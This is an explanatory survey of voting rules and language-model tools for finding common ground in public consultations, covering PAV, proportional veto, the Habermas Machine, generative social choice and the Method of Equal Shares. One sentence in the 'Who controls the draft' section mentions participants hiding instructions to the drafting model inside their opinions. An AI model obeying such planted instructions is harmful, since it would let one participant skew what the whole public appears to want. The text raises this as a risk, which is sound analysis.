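Choosing by total support gives a list entirely about bills. This violates justified representation because the 28 people who want the coal plant closed have no statement on the list, although 20 people are enough to guarantee one. The other two lists meet the standard. The 12 farmers are too few to be guaranteed a place, but they would be guaranteed one on a list of ten, where ten people are enough.

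The last column shows proportional approval voting (PAV), a rule that always meets the standard. The first selected statement that a person agrees with adds 1 to a list's score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. A fifth statement on bills would add only 60 × 1/5, or 12 points, whereas the coal statement adds 28. PAV also meets a stronger standard, which gives larger groups more than one statement. For example, if 40 people agree on the same two statements, at least one of those people must agree with two statements on the list.

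The basic standard is quite weak. If nine of the 28 people also agreed with one of the statements on bills, only 19 would agree with nothing on the list, and a list of five statements on bills would meet the standard. A list that includes one statement everyone agrees with, such as "publish all the costs", meets the standard whatever the other four statements are.

### When nobody has voted on everything

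To check for justified representation, an organiser has to know which people agree with which combinations of statements. In a large forum, most of the possible votes are missing. Participants in Taiwan's Uber conversation cast 14% of the possible votes by Moats and Tseng's count, and about 5% according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022).

Suppose an organiser can report two of three statements, A, B and C. Half the participants agree only with A, and the other half agree with both B and C. Each statement has 50% support, but reporting B and C would leave half the participants without a statement they agree with. If nobody has voted on more than one of the three, the organiser can't tell which pair to avoid. A forum with 1,000 statements has 499,500 pairs, and reporting more than two statements requires information about larger combinations.

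Halpern and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, deciding in advance which statements each person will see requires an impractical number of participants. For some list lengths, the number needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, so doubling the statements could require 2,048 times as many people.

One solution is an algorithm that chooses which statements to show as votes come in. It keeps a provisional list and shows it to new participants together with some other statements. It uses their votes to estimate how much each of the other statements would raise the PAV score. When a statement would clearly raise the score, the algorithm adds it to the list and drops the one whose removal lowers the score least. The number of participants needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

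The team tested this on 13 Polis datasets, with lists of five, seven and ten statements and 20 votes from each participant. A program predicted the missing votes, so the results partly depend on its predictions. The best version of the algorithm provably met the stronger standard in 83% of runs. Choosing the statements with the most agree votes, using everyone's votes on every statement, did so in 62%. Counting votes is therefore often good enough, but it did badly on a deliberately divided set of votes from a general politics forum and a conservative forum on Reddit. About a quarter of those voters agreed with at most one of the ten most popular comments, compared with fewer than a tenth for a PAV-based list.

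An organiser who uses this method has to control which statements people see and set a deadline for new ones, because a late statement may never get enough votes. If the forum has already closed, the organiser can still test a proposed list of statements. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) gives ways to check whether a list would provide justified representation whatever the missing votes were, or only if they were favourable.

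### Proportional veto

Justified representation ignores disagree votes, so a list can meet the standard even if it includes a statement that 80 of the 100 residents detest. If the council wants one statement to represent the whole district, it needs a rule that accounts for opposition.

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed such a rule in 1981. It lets any group of people block a statement if there are enough others that they all prefer. The larger the group, the fewer it needs. A group T blocks statement a if everyone in T prefers every statement in some set S to a, and

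(share of all statements that are in S) > 1 − (share of all people who are in T)

The statements that no group can block make up the proportional veto core. In the earlier example, 18 of the 100 residents rejected statement 1. With 100 statements in total, those 18 people can block it if they all prefer the same 83 others to it. The rule applies to every possible group, so nobody has to divide the residents into opinion groups.

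A finite list always contains at least one statement that no group can block. To find one, an organiser can take one more statement than there are people, have each person in turn strike out their least favourite of those remaining, and keep the one that is left.

Moulin's rule needs rankings, but forums usually collect agree and disagree votes. If ties are broken at random to turn these votes into rankings, the only option to survive can be one that nobody approves, as a three-voter example in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows. The paper proposes a version for approval votes that accounts for how many options each voter approves.

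Some rules for selecting several statements give each group a limited amount of influence, which it can use to support or block statements. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) shows that a group can use up its influence blocking a statement that nobody supported, and then lose one it wanted. The paper proposes rule changes to avoid this.

### Voting rules against AI-written statements

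In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) turn the veto idea into a measure called the critical epsilon. It is the largest amount by which any group exceeds the threshold for blocking a statement, or zero if no group does. For example, 30% of people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the statements to it. If they all prefer 80% to it, the critical epsilon is at least 0.10. Smaller values mean better common ground.

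The team used it to compare voting rules with statements written by a GPT model. For each of six political topics, an AI model played 100 fictional Americans, wrote one statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The team applied the voting rules to only 20 people and 20 statements, then judged the winner against all 100 people and statements. The table gives average results for three of the topics.

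| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze (based on head-to-head majorities) | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0080 | 0.0200 |
| GPT, given the 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.0095 |
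| Random choice from the 100 | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |

The statements chosen by the veto rule beat every AI-written statement on all six topics, and those chosen by the Borda count did so on five. The Borda count's results are more impressive because, unlike the veto rule, it does not select directly for what the critical epsilon measures.

Voting rules probably did well because they choose a statement that the sampled people have already ranked, whereas GPT has to predict how they will react to a new one. Its predictions were reasonable for a mixed population but often poor for a less typical one. When all the fictional voters were conservatives, GPT's statements on abortion averaged between 0.11 and 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random choice and 0.0013 for the veto rule. GPT's average depended on the information it was given about the voters, and descriptions of them helped most.

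AI-written statements could still be useful despite these results, because an organiser can add them to the list and let people vote on all of them together. The voters were also simulated, and real people might disagree in less predictable ways. Chooi and colleagues also tested the voting rules on real ranking data, which included no AI-written statements. Among the standard rules, the Borda count again did best and plurality worst.

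Under the veto rule, people can gain power by posting more statements, because a group's power to block a statement depends on what share of the statements it prefers. The experiment avoided this by giving each person one statement. If coal's supporters are 40% of the participants but write 70 of the 100 statements, and prefer all 70 to the other 30, they can block those 30. Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. In an open forum, organisers would have to merge duplicates or limit how many statements each person can submit.

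### Bland statements and the status quo

Critics of bridging worry that it rewards statements nobody could object to. "The council should spend money wisely" would score close to 1 on group-aware consensus but give the council no useful guidance. The veto rule doesn't solve this, since no group has a reason to block a platitude. Halpern and colleagues found several nearly unanimous statements in most of their Polis datasets.

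They removed every statement that more than 60% of participants supported, and suggest that organisers might do the same to learn about more contentious issues too. But a fixed cut-off also removes useful points of agreement. It would remove statement 2, which has 70% support, and in Taiwan it could have removed the demand that Uber drivers carry insurance. A better test is whether the authority would have to do anything differently if it accepted the statement. Someone has to read the statements to judge this, because it can't be worked out from the votes.

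The insurance example also shows that bridging can select a specific statement. It can only select from what people have written, so organisers who want specific proposals should ask for them. If several statements have a critical epsilon of zero, Chooi and colleagues suggest picking the one with the highest Borda score, which favours a statement people like over one they only tolerate. A proportional list avoids vague statements in another way, by reporting what each large group wants even if the others oppose it.

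A more serious objection is that requiring broad support protects the status quo. When X's raters can't agree on a note, the misleading post stays up without one. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes never won enough agreement to appear. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the monitoring company NewsGuard found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections. Perhaps nobody wrote accurate notes on some of these claims, so bridging isn't necessarily to blame for every failure.

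A public choosing between policies can avoid this bias by listing the status quo as an option. Otherwise, the status quo can win without anyone having voted for it. The power district's council can add "keep the coal plant running" as a statement like any other. Under the veto rule, the plant's neighbours could then block it if there were enough alternatives that they all preferred.

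## Drafting common-ground statements with language models

A selection rule can only choose among statements people have already written. If the power district's ratepayers write only about bills and the farmers only about the pipeline, the rule has no compromise to select. A language model can draft one and predict who would accept it. This saves time but also gives the model some influence over what the public appears to want.

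### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it takes a group of about five people through a question in 15 minutes:

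1. Each participant spends five minutes writing their opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements based on these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 to get four winning drafts, the machine shows them to the participants. They rank the four themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
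5. Each participant privately writes a critique of that statement.
6. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those.
7. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Participants know that an algorithm writes the statements, but they never see one another's opinions. Human mediators sometimes work this way, meeting each side privately before proposing a settlement.

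The smaller model gives each participant i a score r(i, a) for each draft a. DeepMind trained it on earlier participants' rankings, assuming that the probability of i preferring draft a to draft b is

1 / (1 + e^(r(i,b) − r(i,a)))

A draft that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of the time.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there isn't, the method compares chains of majority wins that lead from one draft to another. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win, and a draft wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. The designers chose this method because language models often write near-identical drafts, and these don't split the vote under it.

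### Tests with British participants

In total, 5,734 UK residents took part in the research, including the people whose answers trained the models. Most came from an online recruitment platform.

The team compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were typically longer (126 words compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine therefore did modestly better than amateurs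 and took seconds instead of minutes, though a professional mediator might have done better than either.

Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine drafted some of the statements without them. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

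Discussion through the machine also reduced division. Tessler and colleagues measured this as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100, even if everyone agrees only slightly. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 23% to 39%.

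The score didn't rise in 75 comparison groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, which suggests that seeing other opinions wasn't enough to raise it. But members of these groups couldn't reply to one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine reduces division more than an ordinary conversation does. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so mediation in general may be the cause.

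### The virtual citizens' assembly

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies, brought together a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants used the machine for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of them.

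| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts. It also had no control group, so participants may have changed their minds partly because they spent time thinking about the questions.

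The model might also have pushed everyone's views in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups that received more statements leaning towards "agree" moved further in that direction, and found no significant relationship. This is mildly reassuring, but the test could have missed a small bias, or one introduced through the choice of arguments.

### How much weight minorities got

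To measure the minority's influence, the team used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They placed each opinion and group statement on a line between "I disagree" and "I agree". They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched the group statement's position.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques gave them more than proportional influence. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

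These weights are averages, and they measure only a statement's position between yes and no. A statement about the power plant could have exactly the right position and still leave out the pipeline.

Chooi and colleagues argue that minorities need a guarantee in every discussion, which the Schulze method can't provide. Suppose the model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Schulze treats the 99 as if they were one option, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the proportional veto, even a small minority could block the insult because it prefers so many of the other statements. Chooi and colleagues also prove that the number of drafts needed to reliably find a good statement grows with 1/ε², where ε is the largest critical epsilon the organiser will accept, so halving ε takes about four times as many drafts.

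### Generative social choice

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that the whole group can accept. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, instead produce a short list in which each statement represents an equal share of the population. Their procedure asks a language model to do two things:

- predict how person i would rate statement a, written u(i, a)
- given a set of people and a number r, write the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible

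To produce k statements for n people, the procedure generates a statement that n/k people should like as much as possible, assigns it to the n/k people who like it most, and removes them from the pool. It repeats this with the remaining people until it has k statements.

In the earlier example, 60 of the district's 100 residents wanted low bills, 28 wanted the coal plant closed and 12 farmers wanted the pipeline moved. With five statements, each has to represent 20 people. Three could be about bills and one about closing the plant. That leaves eight of the plant's opponents and all 12 farmers, so the model has to write a fifth statement that suits both groups as well as possible.

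If the model's answers are correct, the result satisfies balanced justified representation, which means that no group of at least n/k people could all rate some other statement t or higher while all rating their assigned statements below t. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write. Ratings show how fully a statement captures a person's view, so assigning everyone a platitude they half like fails the test if 20 people would all rate another statement much higher.

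To prove this, suppose a group breaks the rule, and consider the first of its members to leave the pool. Just before that, the whole group was still in the pool, so the model could have chosen a statement that at least n/k people rated t or higher. Everyone assigned to the statement it did choose, including this person, must therefore have rated it at least t, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem also requires the model to consider everyone still in the pool at once. With 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee representation if the model can only consider 16 people at a time. Random samples are enough if opinions have some structure. The required sample size is then proportional to

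k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ))

Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and d measures how many different patterns of support the possible statements can produce. The sample size doesn't depend on the population's size, so the same method could work for a town or a country. But k⁴ grows quickly, reaching 625 for five statements.

### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, the team asked 100 Americans to describe their views on abortion and rate five example statements. GPT-4o predicted withheld ratings with an average error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. It was worse at identifying which people could agree, so the team grouped people with clustering software and had the model write a statement for each group.

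Three of the final five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but favoured keeping it legal in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated all five, and the team assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

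But when the team simply gave GPT-4o everyone's written answers and asked for five representative statements, 78 of 100 people gave the result one of the top two ratings, compared with 84 for the more elaborate procedure. A difference of six people on one topic is weak evidence that the procedure works better. The procedure also did better on a direct test of representation, which looked for the largest group that, by the theorem's standard, would have preferred the same statement from the other list. That group had five people for the procedure's list and nine for the simple prompt's. Both are well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee, although the team could only test the ten statements people had rated.

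### What happens when predictions are wrong

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how much the guarantee weakens if the model makes mistakes. Suppose the model's predicted ratings are never off by more than β, and that when asked for a popular statement, it finds one with at least a share γ of the best possible support, possibly at a rating up to δ lower than requested. The guarantee then protects only groups that are at least 1/γ times the usual size and whose members would all gain more than 2β + δ.

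If β is 1, γ is 0.8 and δ is 0, a group has to be 25% larger than usual and its members have to gain more than two points, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. β is the largest error, so in the abortion pilot it was probably much higher than the average error of 0.93. No procedure can improve on 2β + δ, so the best way to strengthen the guarantee is to make the predictions more accurate.

Boehmer and colleagues also limit the total length of the list. If nine people in ten share a view, statements about it take up about 90% of the words. This prevents a small group from appearing as important as a large one.

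The PROSE software needs only some text from each person and a word limit. Tests used reviews of medicines and comments by 41 people from Bowling Green's 2018 Polis conversation. For Bowling Green, the average fit between a person and their assigned statement was 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a single prompt containing the same comments. GPT-4o gave these scores using a different prompt, and none of the commenters rated the results.

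### Choosing each word fairly

The Habermas Machine and generative social choice both check whether a statement is fair after the model has written it. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply fairness while the model is writing. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson represent each participant with a copy of the model that is given that person's opinion. If the copy assigns a token a high probability, they take this as a sign that the participant would approve of it.

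Blair and Larson's most successful method keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step, judging each by how well it suits the least satisfied participant. They scored the finished statements by how improbable the text was under that participant's copy of the model, so lower scores are better. The method averaged 2.87, compared with 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine built from an ordinary chatbot and 15.69 for the original. However, only their method selects directly for this score. The original machine also used a different language model, which may explain some of its poor result. The probability the model assigned to a statement was only weakly correlated with people's ratings, and nobody asked participants which of these statements they preferred.

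Blair and Larson also prove a fairness guarantee, but it applies to a lottery over statements, so it doesn't cover a council that has to publish a single statement. They choose the lottery that maximises the product of participants' expected satisfaction. Under this lottery, no group that makes up a share s of the participants could do better by controlling a share s of the probability.

### Similar words and opposite opinions

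Many of these systems use embeddings to find people who agree, on the assumption that similar opinions have similar embeddings. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that ordinary embeddings mostly capture topic and wording. In one example, changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reversed a statement's meaning, but the new statement's embedding was still more similar to the original's (0.87) than the embedding of a statement that expressed the same opinion in different words (0.82).

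The team tested four embedding models on 11 datasets from online consultations. Given something a participant had written and two other statements, the models correctly picked the statement the participant liked better 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On 875 cases designed so that the statement with similar wording expressed the opposite opinion, they were right only 6% to 48% of the time. The models do better than guessing on ordinary data mainly because people who agree also tend to use the same words.

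Software that groups residents by the text they write could put a coal plant's supporters and opponents together because both mention the plant. Training the embeddings on deliberately difficult cases improved the results. If participants have voted on statements about the same topic, keeping only the parts of the embedding that predict those votes works even better. The Habermas Machine's measure of minority influence partly avoids the problem because it uses only a statement's position between agreeing and disagreeing.

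### Summaries of large consultations

Organisers often need a report on thousands of comments rather than a statement for people to sign. Sensemaker, the Jigsaw software that sorted Bowling Green's ideas, uses a language model to identify topics and assign each comment to them. It then uses the votes to find comments with broad agreement and comments that divide people, and the model summarises both. Selecting comments by votes leaves less to the model than using it to infer what people think, but the model still determines the topics and how they are described.

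*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* presents the largest test of such summaries, a dataset called DeliberationBank. In it, 3,000 people gave their opinions on ten questions, and another 4,500 judged summaries of those opinions. They considered whether each summary was informative and neutral, whether it represented their own view, and whether they would approve of it as a basis for policy. The researchers used these judgements to train an automatic judge, which they applied to summaries by 18 language models. The models' summaries persistently underrepresented minority positions.

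This seems to contradict the Habermas Machine's results, but one dissenter in a group of five is much harder to overlook than 20 comments out of a thousand. The machine's participants could also criticize a draft before it became final.

According to the study, a summary can also depend on the order in which the model reads the comments. An organiser who lists comments by date could therefore unintentionally give early participants more influence. The study also found that ordinary language models were poor at predicting how people would judge a summary. This casts doubt on several studies that use such models to score their results, including the PROSE experiments.

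### Agreement without discussion

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people to supplying and rating opinions. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the political theorist Volpe argues that the machine rests on a misreading of Habermas, because Habermas never made consensus the goal that should structure a deliberation.

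Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it fairly describes a disagreement. They add that privacy prevents anyone from dominating the discussion or pressuring others. Participants usually give reasons for their opinions, and the machine can include those reasons in its statements.

This answers only part of the objection. A ratepayer who reads "some residents are concerned about the pipeline" can't ask a farmer what it would do to the fields. The participants also never meet, so there is no reason to expect them to feel warmer toward their opponents, as people reported after America in One Room. The machine's designers acknowledge that participants lose the chance to build relationships. The machine is therefore better suited to preparing for a meeting than to replacing one.

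*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion takes time. This would make it easier to include busy people, but they wouldn't have to consider anyone else's reasons.

### Who controls the draft

A model that writes the options has some power to set the agenda. Participants in the Habermas Machine choose between four drafts, but this protects them only if the drafts differ in ways that matter to them. If all four omit an important issue, it can be added only if someone mentions it in a critique and the machine revises the statement in response. The model's owner could also change its behaviour between consultations without anyone noticing. Fish and colleagues raise the further risk that participants might try to manipulate the model, for example by hiding instructions to it in their opinions.

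*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by the machine's designers, returns to this problem. It calls for building fairness into each part of the system and suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. For large groups, it proposes finding common ground at tables of ten, then among ten tables, and so on up to the whole population. Everyone could inspect the statement from each stage, making it easier to see where an idea disappeared. But an idea that one person in 50 holds could disappear at the first table, even if many people across the population share it.

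Some people will object to an AI mediator whatever the safeguards. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were responding to a description, so trying a good system might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, the participants will be less representative on any question about technology.

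### Wording that hides a conflict

Searching for maximum agreement rewards vague statements, whether a system or a person drafts them. In *Agora* (unrelated to the Polis-like platform of the same name), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) asked 44 students to draft policies that would win as much support as possible from simulated versions of 90 interviewees. Some students could hear the interviewees explain their views, while others saw only how much support each draft got. Students who saw only the level of support tended to write broadly popular but vague statements. An AI judge rated the statements, so the comparison is preliminary, but it suggests that drafters need to know people's reasons as well as their level of support.

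The designers of the Habermas Machine think common ground can also include a statement of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". In the power district, this could be "We agree that the coal plant should close within ten years, but disagree about whether gas or wind should replace it." The council could then act on the agreement and put the disagreement to a vote. But a machine that selects drafts by how much participants like them may not select this kind of statement, so organisers should ask for it explicitly.

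### Checks an organiser can run

Most of these problems are detectable without access to the inside of the model.

| Check | Warning sign |
| --- | --- |
| Shuffle the opinions and draft again | The recommendation changes |
| Use a model from another company | Some arguments appear with only one of the models |
| Remove one group's opinions and draft again | The statement stays the same, so the group had no influence |
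| Ask participants which of their points are missing | Most of the missing points come from a minority |
| Put statements written by people on the final ballot | People's statements win easily |
| Ask supporters what the statement would require in a specific case | They give opposite answers |
| Ask a new sample of the public to rate the statement | Support is much lower than among the participants |

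The question about a specific case takes little effort to ask and directly tests for vague wording. If 80% of the district supports "a fair transition away from coal", but half of those supporters think this allows the plant to run for another 20 years and the other half think it must close next year, they haven't agreed on anything the council can use.

For a list of statements, Fish and colleagues suggest a stricter test called "trust, but verify". Participants vote on the AI's list and on statements that other participants wrote. The organiser adopts the list only if none of the participants' statements shows that a large enough group has gone unrepresented. Otherwise, the organiser can draft a new list or put one together from the statements people have voted on. The guarantee then depends on real votes instead of the model's predictions, but it covers only the statements on the ballot.

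## Combining votes into a decision

After people vote on a set of options, a rule has to turn their votes into one result. Reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, so organisers should choose the rule before they see the votes.

### Eleven voters and three winners

Flanigan and Volić give an example with eleven voters and four options.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
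| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | C | B | D |
| 1 | A | C | D | B |
| 4 | C | A | B | D |
| 5 | B | D | A | C |

A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head: B and D by six votes to five, and C by seven to four. The Borda count, which gives three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, picks B with 20 points to A's 19. Instant-runoff voting picks C. This rule repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to their next choice. D is eliminated first, then A, and C beats B by six votes to five.

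This profile can't be single-peaked. On a shared line, every voter's last choice is at one of the two ends, so at most two options can be ranked last by anyone. Here, B, C and D are each ranked last by at least one voter. Ten of the eleven rankings do fit the line D–B–A–C, and the one in the second row would fit if that voter swapped B and D. The three rules would still pick A, B and C respectively after that swap, so the choice of rule can matter even when a shared line prevents cycles.

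B's win under the Borda count depends on D, which nobody ranks first. Without D on the ballot, A would win with 13 points, and B and C would get 10 each. The Condorcet winner is easier to defend as the group's single preference, because no majority prefers any other option to it. Organisers still need a fallback in case no option qualifies. Black's method, for example, picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count.

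### How often the rules disagree

In large political elections, a Condorcet winner almost always exists. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of ranked ballots.

| Ballots | Number of contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, mostly public elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
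| Polls on a free website | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. A citizens' assembly is closer to these polls than to a state election, so its organisers can't count on a clear winner. Ties probably explain part of the difference, since two options can easily draw when so few people vote.

Flanigan and Volić report that instant-runoff and Condorcet methods elect the same candidate in over 99% of about 3,000 real elections. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) points out that with three candidates and a Condorcet winner, the methods elect different candidates only if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices. A Condorcet winner who survives the first round always wins the second, because it is a head-to-head contest.

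In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives, Nick Begich would have beaten Mary Peltola head-to-head by about 88,000 votes to 79,400, and Sarah Palin by a wider margin, according to the ballot counts in Fox and Bruyns (2025), *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*. But Begich had the fewest first choices, so he was eliminated first, and Peltola won. Peltola could even have lost by gaining support. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had put Peltola first instead, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final round.

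Other pairs of rules disagree more often. Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American elections with five versions of the Borda count, which missed the Condorcet winner in 2.6% to 5.5% of the elections that had one. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covered more varied contests, in which the Borda count and plurality (most first choices) picked the same winner 74% of the time. Rules agreed much less often in contests without a Condorcet winner. People might have voted differently under another rule, and recounts like these don't account for that.

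### Thresholds in assemblies

An assembly often votes on one recommendation at a time, so it needs a threshold more than a way to rank options. The table shows three common rules for an assembly of 40.

| Rule | Needed to adopt a proposal | Effect on the status quo | Effect on a minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | 21 votes | Survives only a tie or a defeat of the proposal | Up to 19 people can lose every vote |
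| 75% supermajority | 30 votes | Survives even if 29 people want a change | Eleven people can block a change but can't bring one about |
| Consent | Nobody has a serious, reasoned objection | Survives until the group has met every objection | One person can block a change |

Consent is less demanding than unanimous support, because members only have to be able to live with a proposal. If someone objects, the group tries to amend the proposal. This gives a small minority influence over the details, but someone has to judge which objections are serious, and a stubborn member can exhaust everyone else.

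Requiring a supermajority can prevent cycles. In a cycle among three options, each person's ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority preferences. Average support for those preferences is therefore at most two thirds, so at least one of them must fall short of any threshold above two thirds. But with a higher threshold, the group may decide nothing. In the power district's cycle, exactly two thirds of residents prefer wind to coal, so a 75% threshold would keep the coal plant open even though most residents would rather replace it with wind turbines.

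High thresholds therefore protect minorities only from change, so they don't help the plant's neighbours, a minority harmed by the status quo. The wording of a proposal can also decide which side has to reach the threshold. If 60% of members want to close the plant, both "close the plant" and "keep the plant open" fail at a 75% threshold. An assembly that uses a supermajority should publish the vote count for every failed proposal so that nobody mistakes the failure for support for the status quo.

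### Greedy counting and the Method of Equal Shares

When a group votes on a budget, several projects can win, and a majority can choose all of them. Most cities use greedy counting, which funds projects in order of votes and skips any that no longer fit the budget. It works with approval and knapsack ballots.

Suppose a council has $100,000 to spend and ten residents vote on how to spend it. Six support both a new school roof and a new clinic roof, which cost $50,000 each. The other four support a farm road, which costs $40,000. Greedy counting funds both roofs, so 40% of the voters get nothing.

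The Method of Equal Shares, which Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2021, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, in this case 10. Only a project's supporters can pay for it. In each round, the method calculates for every unfunded project j

ρ(j) = the smallest ρ for which Σ min(r(i), ρ) ≥ c(j), summing over every supporter i of project j

Here c(j) is the project's cost and r(i) is how much money supporter i has left. The supporters split the cost equally, except that anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever they have left and the others make up the difference. The method funds the project with the lowest ρ, deducts the payments, and repeats until no remaining project's supporters can afford it.

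Either roof would cost its six supporters 8.33 each, and the road would cost its four supporters 10 each. The method breaks the tie between the roofs and funds one of them. Its supporters then have a total of 10 left, which is too little for the second roof. The other four people spend all their money on the road. The council has funded one roof and the road for 90, and 10 remains unspent.

Leftover money is a serious problem in practice. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that the method on its own spends an average of only 45% of the budget in real cases. The usual remedy, Add1, repeatedly raises everyone's starting money by one unit and recalculates the result, stopping before the winning projects exceed the real budget. It doesn't help here, because the second roof only becomes affordable once each person has 16.67, and all three projects together cost 140,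 more than the real budget.

The formula favours projects that cost little per supporter. Organisers can instead divide ρ(j) by the project's cost, which prioritises the projects with the most votes as long as their supporters can pay. Either way, the method gives large groups with shared preferences a version of justified representation adapted to budgets.

### Wieliczka and Aarau

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use the method, for environmental projects in April 2023. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) compares the result with what greedy counting would have selected from the same 6,586 ballots. Each voter's equal share of the one million złoty budget was about 151 złoty, which Add1 raised to 313. The town funded 30 of 64 projects and had less than 5,000 złoty left.

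| | Greedy counting | Equal Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters with none of their projects funded | 28% | 18% |
| The same, among people who voted for at least two projects | 15% | 9% |
| Average number of a voter's projects funded | 1.47 | 1.61 |

Equal Shares dropped four of the projects that greedy counting would have funded and used the money for eleven others. Some of these were in the south of the municipality, which would otherwise have got nothing. About half the voters had chosen only one project, so no rule could have satisfied everyone. The method's inventors took part in this analysis, but the comparison is simple arithmetic on the ballots.

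In Aarau, Switzerland, 1,800 people each distributed ten points among at least three projects. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, Equal Shares funded 17 of the 33 projects from a budget of 50,000 Swiss francs. Most of the 17 were cheap, and every district had at least one. Greedy counting would have funded only citywide projects and those in the central district.

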